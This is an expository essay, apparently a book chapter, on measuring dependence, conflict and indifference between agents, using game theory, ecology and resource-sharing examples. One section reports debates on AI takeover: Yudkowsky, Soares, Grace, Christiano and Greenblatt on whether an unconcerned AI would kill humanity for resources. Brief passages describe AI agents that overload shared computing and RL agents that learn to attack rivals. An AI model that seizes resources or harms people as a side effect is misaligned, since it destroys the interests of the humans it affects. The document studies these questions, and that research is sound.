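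Across the rows, the common-interest part is 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the zero-sum part is 1, 2, −1 and 0. Both parts have nonzero values, although the two performers have no common interest and no conflict. In the zero-sum game, the violinist performs to increase her lead and the juggler performs to reduce it, which leaves her with 1. The coco value is therefore 3 + 1 = 4 for the violinist and 3 − 1 = 2 for the juggler, which is what each would earn alone, and neither pays the other.

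So the value is right, but the parts are misleading. The split turns $4 that only the violinist receives into $2 for each performer plus a $2 transfer from the juggler to the violinist. The zero-sum share also hardly distinguishes the two performers, who have nothing to do with each other (50%), from the original hot-dog vendors, whose conflict and common interest are about equally strong (51%).

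### Own, partner and joint effects

In their interdependence theory, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut divided payoffs in a way that allows for indifference. A player's payoff can depend on the player's own action (the own effect), on the other player's action (the partner effect, or fate control), and on how the two actions combine (the joint effect, or behaviour control).

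For the hot-dog vendors, each effect is half the difference between two average earnings. Vendor 1 earns 450 on average at the beach and 180 at the airport, so her own effect is 135. She earns 270 on average when Vendor 2 is at the beach and 360 when he is at the airport, so the partner effect is −45. She earns 210 on average when they choose the same place and 420 when they choose different ones, so the joint effect is −105. The same steps give Vendor 2's effects.

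| | Own effect | Partner effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1** | +135 | −45 | −105 |
| **Vendor 2** | +45 | −15 | −35 |

Using half-differences makes the average and the effects add up to the original payoffs. Vendor 1's average payoff over all four cells is 315. If she goes to the beach and Vendor 2 goes to the airport, she gets 315 + 135 + 45 + 105 = 600.

The positive own effects mean each vendor does better at the beach. The negative partner effects mean each does better when the other stays away from the beach, so they compete for it. The negative joint effects mean both do better in different places, so they have a common interest in spreading out. But each vendor's own effect outweighs the joint effect, so without an agreement both go to the beach. Vendor 1's effects are all three times as large as Vendor 2's because she earns three times as much per customer.

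The violinist's own effect is 2 and the juggler's is 1, and all of their partner and joint effects are zero, which makes this a case of indifference. *Entry #1* of an atlas of social situations (Kelley, Holmes and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of two students who share a large flat but study in separate rooms. *Entry #2* covers the case in which only the partner effect remains. Its example is two young siblings poking each other in the back seat of a car, where neither has room to dodge, so each child's comfort depends entirely on what the other does. When only the joint effect remains, the players are like the two drivers on a road without rules.

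### How much dependence, and how much conflict

Victor and Blackburn turn these effects into two indices. The first is the share of a player's squared effects that involves the other player:

$$\text{dependence} = \frac{\text{partner}^2 + \text{joint}^2}{\text{own}^2 + \text{partner}^2 + \text{joint}^2}$$

It runs from 0, when a player's payoff depends only on its own action, to 1, when the player's own action has no effect by itself. The second index, which Victor and Blackburn take from Kelley and Thibaut, measures whether the effects agree:

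$$\text{correspondence} = \frac{2\,(\text{own}_1\,\text{partner}_2 + \text{own}_2\,\text{partner}_1 + \text{joint}_1\,\text{joint}_2)}{\text{sum of all six squared effects}}$$

The first product compares how player 1's action affects each player. It is positive if the same action helps both. The index runs from −1 for complete conflict to +1 for complete agreement. When the two players' payoffs vary equally, the index is the correlation between their payoffs. In each game below, the dependence index is the same for both players.

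| Game | Dependence | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Violinist and juggler | 0 | 0 |
| Hot-dog vendors | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Network users in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Matching Pennies | 1 | −1 |
| Two drivers on a road without rules | 1 | +1 |

The performers and the vendors both have a correspondence near zero, but their dependence is very different. The vendors' correspondence is near zero because their competition for the beach almost cancels out their common interest in spreading out, whereas the performers have neither competition nor common interest. A single scale from conflict to agreement therefore cannot distinguish indifference from an even mixture of conflict and agreement. The zero-sum share has the same limitation because it equals (1 − correspondence)/2 and so contains the same information.

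Correspondence between the sales and credit managers is −0.8 when the customer is doubtful and +0.8 when the customer is reliable. Dependence is 0.2 in both cases.

People seem to recognise the distinction between dependence and conflict. In *How do people think about interdependence?*, Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018) wrote 242 questionnaire items to test whether people perceive the six dimensions that later versions of the theory describe. People reliably distinguished five of these: mutual dependence, conflict, power, how much an interaction affects future ones, and how well the parties know each other's preferences. They did not treat the sixth, the need to coordinate, as separate, even though it appears as the joint effect in a payoff table.

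Players differ in power when one has more control over payoffs than the other. Wildschut and Insko varied this control in their experiment with students. In some games, one player could change the other's payoff by 40 points, while the other could change the first player's by only 20. In other games, one player could change their own payoff by 40 points, while the other could change theirs by only 20. In both cases, players with more control chose competitively more often than players with equal or less control. Dependence can be unequal outside the laboratory too. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) uses a matrix with separate entries for how much each actor depends on the other. An entry is larger when the goal at stake is more important and the other actor is harder to replace. It measures the strength of a dependence but does not show whether the two actors' interests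 agree.

Victor and Blackburn's indices both give all four cells of the table equal weight. The cell in which both vendors go to the airport counts as much as the one in which both go to the beach, although neither vendor has a reason to choose the airport. If each vendor could also overturn the other's cart, dependence would probably rise even if neither ever did. The correspondence index also changes if only Vendor 2's payoffs are measured in cents instead of dollars, but the dependence index stays the same because it compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs.

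The effects are hard to measure outside an experiment. Victor and Blackburn mention researchers who tried to build such tables from car dealers' and distributors' answers, but reported serious problems with the reliability and validity of their data.

### Potential and harmonic games

The coco value and the two indices do not describe what happens if the players keep adjusting their actions to each other. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits a game into potential, harmonic and non-strategic components, which are relevant to this question.

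When a player changes its action in the potential component, a single number called the potential changes by exactly the same amount as that player's payoff. Players who keep improving their own payoffs therefore keep raising the potential. The potential cannot rise forever in a game with a finite number of outcomes, so the players eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

In the harmonic component, players' successive improvements form cycles. Matching Pennies is a harmonic game, because whoever is losing always wants to turn over their coin, which then gives the other player a reason to do the same. Candogan and colleagues also describe three drivers choosing between two roads. The first wants to avoid both of the others, the second wants to avoid the third, and the third wants to share a road with the second. The third driver would keep following the second from one road to the other.

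The non-strategic component is the part of a player's payoff that doesn't depend on its own action. It doesn't affect the player's choice, but it can greatly affect how much the player receives.

In a two-by-two game, these components can be calculated from the own, partner and joint effects. The potential component contains both players' own effects and the average of their joint effects. The harmonic component contains half of the difference between the joint effects, and the non-strategic component contains the partner effects and the average payoffs. The vendors' joint effects are −105 and −35, so the potential component has a joint effect of −70 for each. The harmonic component has joint effects of −35 for Vendor 1 and +35 for Vendor 2, which makes it a game of Matching Pennies. In this component alone, Vendor 2 does better in the same place as Vendor 1, although in the full game he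 earns more when they are apart. The harmonic component is present only because Vendor 1 earns more per customer. If they earned the same amount per customer, it would be zero, but they would still compete for customers on the beach.

The harmonic component does not include every conflict of interest, although Candogan and colleagues describe it as representing such conflicts. The Prisoner's Dilemma between the two network users has no harmonic component. Each user gains slightly by continuing to send at full speed, and the much larger delay this causes the other user lies entirely in the non-strategic component. If each user's sending sped up the other's connection by as much as it now slows it down, both would still keep sending, but this equilibrium would be the best outcome for both. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the non-strategic component can make a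 game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, those that allow no Pareto improvement.

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) builds on this work with a single number that measures how close a game is to a potential game. The number is zero for a harmonic game. It helps predict whether players who keep adjusting their strategies will eventually stop changing them, but players can settle quickly on an outcome that is bad for everyone. The violinist and the juggler are also playing a potential game, so the number does not distinguish their indifference from the network users' conflict.

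### Scoring groups and their goals

The decomposition into potential and harmonic components works for any number of players, but the coco value is limited to two because it relies on the solution of a two-player zero-sum game. In larger groups, it also matters who sides with whom. *Coopetitive Index* (2025) extends a measure by Aleandri and Dall'Aglio of whether a coalition tends to act as a unit or to split into smaller groups. The measure uses one set of probabilities for how the coalition might divide and another for how it might deal with outsiders. The earlier version covered only coalitions that win or lose, while the new one allows a coalition to be worth any amount. Both versions require knowing what each possible coalition could achieve.

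That information is rarely available for a large population of people and AI agents. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, therefore start from goals instead of payoffs. Their misalignment score is the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals in some "problem area", such as how a self-driving car should behave just before a crash. If ten agents divide equally between two incompatible goals, 25 of the 45 pairs disagree, and the score is 0.56. If they split nine to one, only 9 pairs disagree, and the score is 0.20. In simulations with large populations, the score approached one half for two equally common goals and two thirds for three.

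Goals can also be partly incompatible, and agents can care more about some areas than others. A pair's score for an area is the probability that their goals conflict times the geometric mean of the weights they give it. If one agent gives it a weight of 1 and the other 0.25, a complete conflict scores 0.5. If either gives it a weight of 0, the conflict doesn't count. The overall score is the average over all areas. Two agents who agree completely about one area and disagree completely about another can therefore score 0.5, the same as two who half disagree about both, though their scores for the separate areas differ.

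If weights are ignored, the score for two agents and one area is the probability of conflict that the analyst entered. Analysts can therefore use the method to summarise known disagreements across a population, but not to find out whether two particular goals conflict. For example, the warehouse robots' goals are compatible when the robots need 9 hours of charging between them and partly incompatible when they need 12, so an analyst who knew only the goals could not assign the right probability.

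The score also treats two identical goals as compatible by definition. If two people both have the goal "I get the last seat on the train", they score 0 if the analyst records one shared goal and 1 if the analyst records a separate goal for each person. An agent with no goal in an area also scores 0 with everyone there. Cattle that trample beetles have no goal concerning beetles, so the herd and the beetles would score 0 in that area. A score of 0 can therefore mean that two agents cooperate, that they have nothing to do with each other, or that one harms the other without noticing.

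## Indifference: when neither system affects the other

Two systems are indifferent to each other when nothing either has reason to do changes what the other can attain. Cattle that trample beetles while paying them no attention don't meet this definition, because the beetles die, although in everyday speech we would call the cattle indifferent. The everyday word also describes how a system makes its choices. It covers both unconcern, which means giving the other's goal no weight, and inattention, which means not modelling the other at all.

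Indifference, unconcern and inattention can each occur without the other two. Two sisters sitting exams in different countries on the same morning are indifferent in this sense, because nothing either one writes changes the other's mark, yet each hopes the other will pass and keeps thinking about her. A burglar who studies a family's routine for weeks is unconcerned with their goals, but he models them closely and affects them. A driver who would never knowingly hurt a cyclist is inattentive but not unconcerned if he opens his car door without looking and knocks one over.

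The sisters' relationship is one of indifference only if each sister's payoff is just her own mark. If each sister's payoff also included her pleasure when the other passes, one sister's revision would raise the other's payoff.

Some simulations of large numbers of agents assume that the agents ignore each other. *Types and Priorities of Multi-Agent System Interactions* (Ngobye, de Groot and van der Weide, 2010) describes a model of farming in part of the Philippines in which each farmer chooses crops according to markets, slopes and personal preference, unaware of any neighbour. Its predictions matched real land use 70% of the time. That is a good result for a model without interaction, but it doesn't show that the real farmers had no effect on each other. A farmer who draws water upstream can reduce a neighbour's harvest without changing which crop either of them plants.

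Ngobye and colleagues also use "no direct interaction" to include farmers who learn by looking at a neighbour's crops. By the payoff test this isn't indifference, because the onlooker can learn something useful from the neighbour's choice of planting date. Another of their examples is *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. The creatures end up crowded into one corner of an aquarium, as if attracted to one another, although each only moves at random until it finds food. None of them attends to the others, but once crowded together they share a food supply and will compete if it runs short.

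### How much surplus indifference needs

Indifference holds if two systems use separate resources, or share one that is large enough for both, and if neither has side effects that reach the other. For a shared resource with capacity *K* and demands *a* and *b*, "large enough" means

$$a + b \le K$$

The two warehouse robots met this condition when they needed 4 and 5 of the charger's 10 hours. Suppose robot A takes on an extra route and now needs 6 hours, bringing the total to 11. The timer then gives each robot half an hour less than it needs, so A completes 92% of its deliveries and B completes 90%. B loses a slightly larger share than A, even though its own work hasn't changed, because half an hour is a larger part of 5 hours than of 6.

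A shortage can also occur when the daily total is sufficient. If both robots have to charge during the same lunch break, one must wait, even if the charger is idle all afternoon. The condition therefore has to hold at each moment, unless the robots can charge at other times.

Dividing the resource in advance can restore indifference. If the manager reserves five hours for each robot, each has what Nechansky calls a niche, and A's extra route uses only A's hours. The drawback is wasted capacity. Suppose each robot needs 3 hours on a quiet day and 7 on a busy one, and both kinds of day are equally likely for each robot, regardless of the other's day. The four combinations below are then equally common.

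| A needs | B needs | Hours short if they share | Hours short with five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **2** |

In the second and third rows, two reserved hours go unused while the busy robot is two hours short. Dividing the hours therefore reduces the charging the robots get from 9 hours a day to 8, on average. The manager could instead provide 14 hours of charging, enough for two busy robots, but the robots need only 10 on an average day, so four hours would go unused.

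A compromise is to give each robot first claim on its own five hours and let the other use whatever is left. The average shortage falls back to one hour. This is no longer indifference, since B now benefits when A needs less than its five hours, but A can never leave B with less than five.

Dividing a shared resource doesn't remove every conflict. While the manager is deciding whether A should have five hours or six, the robots' interests conflict over the sixth hour. Afterwards, B's share is safe only if the timer locks A out. Some shared resources, such as the air, are also very hard to divide.

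### Harm as a side effect

A foundry and a laundry stand side by side. They buy different supplies and serve different customers, but soot from the foundry settles on the laundry's sheets. Economists call such an effect an externality: a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Suppose the soot costs the laundry $150 a day in rewashing, and a filter would cost the foundry $1 a day. An unconcerned foundry won't buy the filter, because the dollar appears in its accounts and the $150 doesn't. If it gave each dollar of the laundry's loss a weight of *w*, it would buy the filter whenever

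$$150w > 1$$

A weight of less than one cent on the dollar would be enough. When protection is this cheap, a little concern has nearly the same result as a lot, and a very different result from none. The laundry could also pay for the filter if the two businesses can communicate.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described harm of this kind when he wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, quotes the remark to explain why an AI that was "truly indifferent" to humanity would destroy it. In the terms used here, such an AI would be unconcerned, and its relation to people would be competition. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (Caplan 2016), Yudkowsky described this as an opportunity cost, since an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gives up some paperclips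 by leaving you alive.

The remark refutes the idea that people are safe from an AI as long as it has no reason to hate them, since burglars and foundries also do harm without hatred. But an unconcerned system won't necessarily do harm. A thermostat is unconcerned with the people in the room and doesn't harm them. The AI must also have a use for people's atoms, be able to take them, and gain more from them than it loses by taking them. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could rearrange matter molecule by molecule and could always use more material for its goal, however much it already had. Whether powerful systems tend to have such goals is a separate argument.

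Soares considers the objection that the AI could leave Earth alone and mine asteroids. He answers that it could use both Earth and the asteroids. It would have reason to extract energy from living things if they contain more than the extraction uses, and he thinks they do. Even if it never touched anybody, surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze Earth as a side effect.

### Why people don't trade with ants

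*We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, repairing cracks or chasing other insects away from crops, and that nobody can take this work from them by force. Grace is disputing the usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants, which is that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't simply take. People often bring up this lack of trade with ants when someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them.

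She also estimates a price. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so she allows $5 to make the work attractive. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg carcass in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria collects less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. The colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour. These figures are rough and seem inconsistent, since a colony that needs 2 kg of food a day should carry off more than 70 grams, but they make it plausible that the ants' cleaning could be worth the cost of feeding them.

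Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Some deals would need very little communication. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, both sides would gain. An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply to it.

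Cooperation between people and wild animals supports her on this point. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022) describes how people in parts of Africa find honey with the help of a bird, the greater honeyguide. The bird leads them to a bees' nest, they subdue the bees with fire and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. The signals are simple. Of the 77 honeyguide users in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), 74 made sounds, mostly whistles, to keep the bird's attention on the way. Half of those who whistled used the same whistles with their livestock or other domestic animals. One hunter said any sound would do, as long as it didn't imitate an animal such as a bird of prey.

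But communication isn't enough to sustain such a partnership. van der Wal and colleagues report that cooperation with honeyguides has disappeared from many places in recent generations. In Australia, people and orcas hunted whales together for nearly a hundred years. This ended when European settlers forced the Indigenous hunters who knew how to work with the orcas out of the area, even though the orcas could still have herded whales toward the shore.

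Grace concedes that her case has another weakness, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. Soares presses this point, arguing that people keep cows because nobody yet knows how to rearrange a cow's matter into something more useful. Horses lost their economic use when cars arrived, and their numbers fell sharply. Those that remain are alive because some people like horses. He thinks an AI that could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do that instead of trading with the person.

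Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the result assumes that the weaker country goes on existing. It doesn't guarantee that the weaker country's work is worth more to the stronger one than its land.

These arguments can be put together by comparing what an unconcerned stronger system gains from each of its options.

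| Option | Gain to the stronger system |
|---|---|
| Leave the weaker system alone | 0 |
| Take what it has | Value of its resources − cost of taking them |
| Trade with it | Value of its services − price − cost of communicating |

Ants in a forest have little worth taking and nobody can negotiate with them, so people mostly leave them alone. Ants in a kitchen occupy space that people want, and poison is cheap, so people often kill them. Grace argues that better communication makes trade more attractive. Soares and Yudkowsky add that greater ability also raises the gain from taking, because a more capable system can take things more easily and find more uses for them. These effects favour opposite choices, so we can't tell from the ant analogy which option an AI would choose. That depends on how much people's work is worth to it compared with the land, energy and material they use.

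### A small cost and a small concern

Some people expect powerful AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky's reply starts from how little sunlight Earth receives. At Earth's distance from the Sun, with *r* as Earth's radius and *d* as that distance, its share is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. Similarly, an AI that wants all the Sun's energy and doesn't value people won't leave a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach Earth.

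Readers objected to the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault gives large sums to charity. Another noted that he couldn't send $77 to everybody, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. A third thought it was easier to let people keep sunlight they already have than to give them a gift. These are good objections to the choice of Arnault, who has some concern for other people, but they don't address the narrower claim that a large surplus gives a wholly unconcerned system no reason to share.

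In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth is more likely to kill people than collectors around the Sun. By his figures, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on many causes they barely care about. Like the foundry with the cheap filter, the AI would give up little by preventing the harm, so a tiny amount of concern could save billions of lives. Soares answers that he was arguing only about an AI with no concern at all. The two therefore agree on much of what such an AI would do, and disagree mainly about how likely it is that an AI would have no concern.

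Ryan Greenblatt estimates the odds in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that AIs that had seized power would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else would reward them for it. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail at about 20%. For example, AIs racing one another might be unable to risk even a short delay, or an AI might never get around to something so minor. After some adjustments, he arrives at a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. A reader who accepted the outline of the argument put the chance of even slight concern at 10 to 15%, and nobody has data that could decide between these guesses.

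A little concern for people may also protect them less than it seems to. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and still keep people alive in a shelter, since that takes fewer resources than preserving the planet.

### Whether being ignored is safe

Fiji's ants show how a weaker side can decline when the stronger one hardly notices it. OIST's *Island ant communities show signs of ‘insect apocalypse’* (2025) describes how researchers sequenced the genomes of thousands of museum specimens from more than a hundred species to work out whether each population had grown or shrunk. They found signs of decline in 79% of the species that live only in Fiji. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (Liu, 2025) dates the start of the decline to as early as 3,000 years ago, when people first reached the islands. Most of the decline seems to have happened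 in the last few hundred years, alongside European colonisation, global trade and modern farming.

The match in timing doesn't prove that people caused the decline, but the species most sensitive to disturbed habitat were among those that declined, as one would expect if people were the cause. Hardly anyone who cleared land for crops can have wanted to harm ants found only in Fiji. The ant species that people brought to the islands, most of them probably by accident, are booming.

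A weaker system that is unharmed today can lose the surplus that protects it when the stronger system's demand grows. If robot B has reserved hours and a timer that enforces them, it is protected from A's extra routes no matter how much weight A gives to B's deliveries. A nature reserve can protect ants from farming in the same way, but ants can't ask for one, so they depend on people who care enough to create and enforce it.

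## Competition for a shared resource

When two systems together want more of a rival resource than there is, each benefits if the other gets less, even if neither's goal mentions the other. The two warehouse robots became competitors in this way when together they needed more than the charger's 10 hours. But their interests conflict only over how to divide the hours. Both would lose from a power cut and gain from a faster charger.

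### Using up, blocking and attacking

Robot A can leave B short of charge simply by charging. It can also stay parked on the charger with a full battery, which keeps B away without using any power, or ram B and break one of its wheels. Ecologists call it exploitative competition when an animal merely consumes what others need, and interference competition when it actively keeps them from getting it, usually by aggression. *Physical evidence of direct antagonistic interactions between trematodes in the host gut*, which uses these definitions, describes parasitic flatworms attacking members of their own species inside a host. The attacks left swellings on the victims, though the researchers had not yet shown that any worm died of them. Interference can also be nonviolent, as when one species of desert ant plugs the nest entrances of harvester ants with small stones so that the harvesters can't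 get out to forage.

A system benefits from using a resource whether or not it has a rival. Blocking or attacking a rival takes time and energy, and a system that is indifferent to how its rival fares gains only what the rival would otherwise have taken. Such a system therefore has a reason to block or attack only when the resource is scarce enough for that gain to outweigh the effort.

Different kinds of competition also call for different defences. Female red deer and their young can avoid the large males by feeding when the males are elsewhere, but the grass that the males have already eaten is still gone. A species that feeds by day and one that feeds by night can compete for the same plants without ever meeting.

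A competitor can also harm another through a third party. After people brought snowshoe hares to Newfoundland, the native Arctic hares disappeared from the woods. One explanation is that the snowshoe hares fed a growing population of lynx, which then hunted the Arctic hares as well. Ecologists call this "apparent competition" because the two prey species share a predator rather than a food source. It still counts as competition under the payoff test, since more snowshoe hares mean fewer Arctic hares.

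### What a contest costs

In some contests the prize stays the same however hard the rivals compete, as when a timer divides the charger's 10 hours between the two robots. If the robots instead waste two hours a day pushing each other off the charger, only 8 hours of charging are left. Both would gain an hour a day by stopping if they share the loss equally. They still disagree about how to divide the time, but they now have a common interest in a less wasteful way of deciding.

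Rivals can waste much of a prize without damaging the prize itself. Suppose two firms want a contract worth $100,000, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend on their bids. If the first firm spends *x* and the second spends *y*, the first can expect to gain

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{x}{x+y} - x$$

In equilibrium, each firm spends $25,000, has an even chance of winning the contract, and expects $25,000 after costs. Together they spend half of the contract's $100,000 value. If both spent only $1,000, each would still have an even chance and would expect $49,000. But either firm could then raise its own spending to $9,000, win nine times out of ten, and expect $81,000, so neither can safely keep its spending low without an agreement that both trust.

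### The Lotka-Volterra model

Competitors can lose a little to each other or a great deal. Ecologists measure how much with a pair of equations whose foundations, according to *Resource competition and technological diversity*, Vito Volterra, Alfred Lotka and Georgy Gause laid between the mid-1920s and the mid-1930s. For two populations of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$, the equations are

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\,\frac{K_1 - N_1 - \alpha N_2}{K_1}$$

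$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\,\frac{K_2 - N_2 - \beta N_1}{K_2}$$

The left side of the first equation is how fast population 1 grows or shrinks. On the right, $r_1$ is its growth rate per member when it has plenty of room. $K_1$ is its carrying capacity, the largest number the environment can support without population 2. The coupling $\alpha$ is how much of population 1's room one member of population 2 takes up, compared with one member of population 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, two members of population 2 take up as much room as one extra member of population 1. The fraction is the share of population 1's room that is still free. Population 1 stops growing when the fraction reaches zero and shrinks when it is negative. The second equation works the same way, with $\beta$ as the effect of population 1 on population 2.

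Only the members of a population choose actions. The population's size roughly measures how well they are doing, so it can be used in place of a payoff.

Suppose both populations have a capacity of 100 and the same coupling, *c*, in each direction. If they settle at the same size *N*, the free room must be zero, so

$$100 - N - cN = 0, \qquad N = \frac{100}{1+c}$$

*In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers* also looks for the sizes at which growth stops, in order to predict whether one of two contagious tumours of the Tasmanian devil will displace the other when their cells grow together in the laboratory. The symmetric case gives these results:

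| Coupling | Where the populations settle | Loss compared with living alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 each | None |
| 0.25 | 80 each | 20% |
| 0.5 | About 67 each | 33% |
| 0.9 | About 53 each | 47% |
| Above 1 | One at 100, the other at 0 | None for one, everything for the other |

A coupling of 0 represents indifference, because each population grows as if the other did not exist. At 0.5 the two compete, and both persist at two-thirds of the size each would reach alone. Their combined size is 133, more than either could reach alone.

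If a few members of population 2 arrive after population 1 has filled the environment with 100 members, the room left for them is 100 − 100*c*. The outcome changes at a coupling of 1 because this room falls to zero there. At 0.5 the room is 50, so the newcomers multiply, while at 1.5 it is −50, so they die out. The equation also allows both populations to stay at 40 when the coupling is 1.5, but this balance is unstable. If one has 41 members and the other 39, the larger has half a place free and the smaller is half a place short. The gap then widens until only the larger population is left.

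*Synthetic Ecosystems* (Solé, Maull and colleagues, 2024) lists three possible outcomes for the model: both species persist, either can win depending on which starts ahead, or the same one always wins. The third outcome can't occur in the symmetric case, but it can when capacities are unequal. For example, population 1 might have a capacity of 100 and population 2 a capacity of 60, with a coupling of 0.7 both ways. When population 1 is at capacity, newcomers from population 2 have 60 − 0.7 × 100 = −10 places and die out. When population 2 is at capacity, newcomers from population 1 have 100 − 0.7 × 60 = 58 places and take over. Rivals with a coupling below 1 can therefore coexist only if their capacities are not too far apart.

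The value of the coupling depends on what the populations share. Volterra and Lotka considered two species that live on one food, so each grows more slowly as the total amount eaten rises. Suppose species 1 grows until the two together eat 60 kg a day, but species 2 grows only until that total reaches 50 kg. Species 1 will push consumption past 50 kg, and species 2 will then decline until it dies out. Both can persist only if their limits are exactly equal. Ecologists call this result the competitive exclusion principle and associate it with Gause, who grew two species of *Paramecium* together and saw one displace the other.

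If two species with equal appetites and limits ate exactly the same food, the coupling would be 1. It falls below 1 when they also use some different foods, places or times of day. It rises above 1 when each harms its rival more than its own kind, which usually requires interference. Some bacteria, for example, release toxins that harm closely related bacteria but are harmless to themselves.

A coupling calculated from population counts doesn't show whether species are using the same resources or interfering with each other. *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management* applies the equations to the barred owl and the threatened northern spotted owl, and its competition terms combine both effects. Other evidence would be needed to tell whether the barred owls were eating the spotted owls' prey or driving the spotted owls away. The model also keeps the couplings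 constant, whereas animals can change what they eat and whom they avoid. Lions sometimes steal cheetahs' kills, yet the two species persist in the same places.

### The tragedy of the commons

Competition over a fixed supply leaves one side with more and the other with less. When the supply depends on how heavily the rivals use it, competition can leave all of them worse off. This is called the tragedy of the commons, a phrase the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 with the example of herders on a shared pasture.

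Suppose two herders share a pasture on which each cow gives fewer litres of milk a day the more cows there are:

$$\text{milk per cow} = 12 - \text{number of cows}$$

Each herder decides whether to keep three cows or four. The table gives each herder's daily milk in litres, with the first herder's amount first.

| | Second keeps 3 cows | Second keeps 4 cows |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps 3 cows** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
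| **First keeps 4 cows** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

A fourth cow gives the first herder 2 more litres if the second keeps three cows, and 1 more litre if the second keeps four. The same is true for the second herder, so both keep four cows and get 16 litres each, although they would each get 18 if both kept three. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whichever herder adds a fourth cow first gains 2 litres, while the other loses 3.

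The waste grows with the number of herders, because each one bears a smaller share of the damage that an extra cow does. For the next table, we assume that every herder adds cows until one more would reduce the total milk from her own cows.

| Herders | Cows on the pasture | Total milk | Milk per herder | Milk per herder with 6 cows in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 18 |
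| 3 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 3.3 |

A herder who owns the whole pasture stops at six cows because she would bear the whole loss of milk from adding more. Eleven herders who share it keep only one cow each, but together they get less than a third of the milk it could give. None of them wants to harm the others, but each would be worse off if she alone sold her cow. In this example the grass recovers as soon as the cows leave. In a fishery or a forest, overuse today also reduces what is left for next year.

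AI agents that share computing power or bandwidth can overload it in the same way. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "competitive resource overreach". *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that learning from rewards made such overloads more common among seven small language models when capacity was scarce.

### Gathering apples and hunting in packs

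The herders could only choose how much to use. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents that could also attack each other. In their simple video game, Gathering, two agents walk around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

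Each agent had its own small neural network, which started with random actions and learned from the points it received which actions worked best in the long run. Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured aggressiveness by how often the agents fired while both were in play.

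Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time. They were less aggressive when removal was brief or apples were plentiful. An agent had nothing to gain from being alone if the apples grew back faster than it could pick them. An apple earned the same points in every version, so the agents had no concern for each other in any of them, and their aggression varied with whether an attack was worth the effort.

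The researchers then took peaceful agents from the plentiful versions and aggressive agents from the scarce ones, paired them in every combination, and used their average scores to fill in payoff tables. Most of the tables that showed a conflict between individual and common interest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent did best against a peaceful one, which never had the apples to itself. Two aggressive agents kept removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but each scored less than a peaceful agent paired with another peaceful agent.

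*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, reports that more capable agents, those with larger networks, fired at rivals more often however scarce the apples were. The original paper's explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that gave more weight to future points also fired more, because an attack takes time now and brings apples only later.

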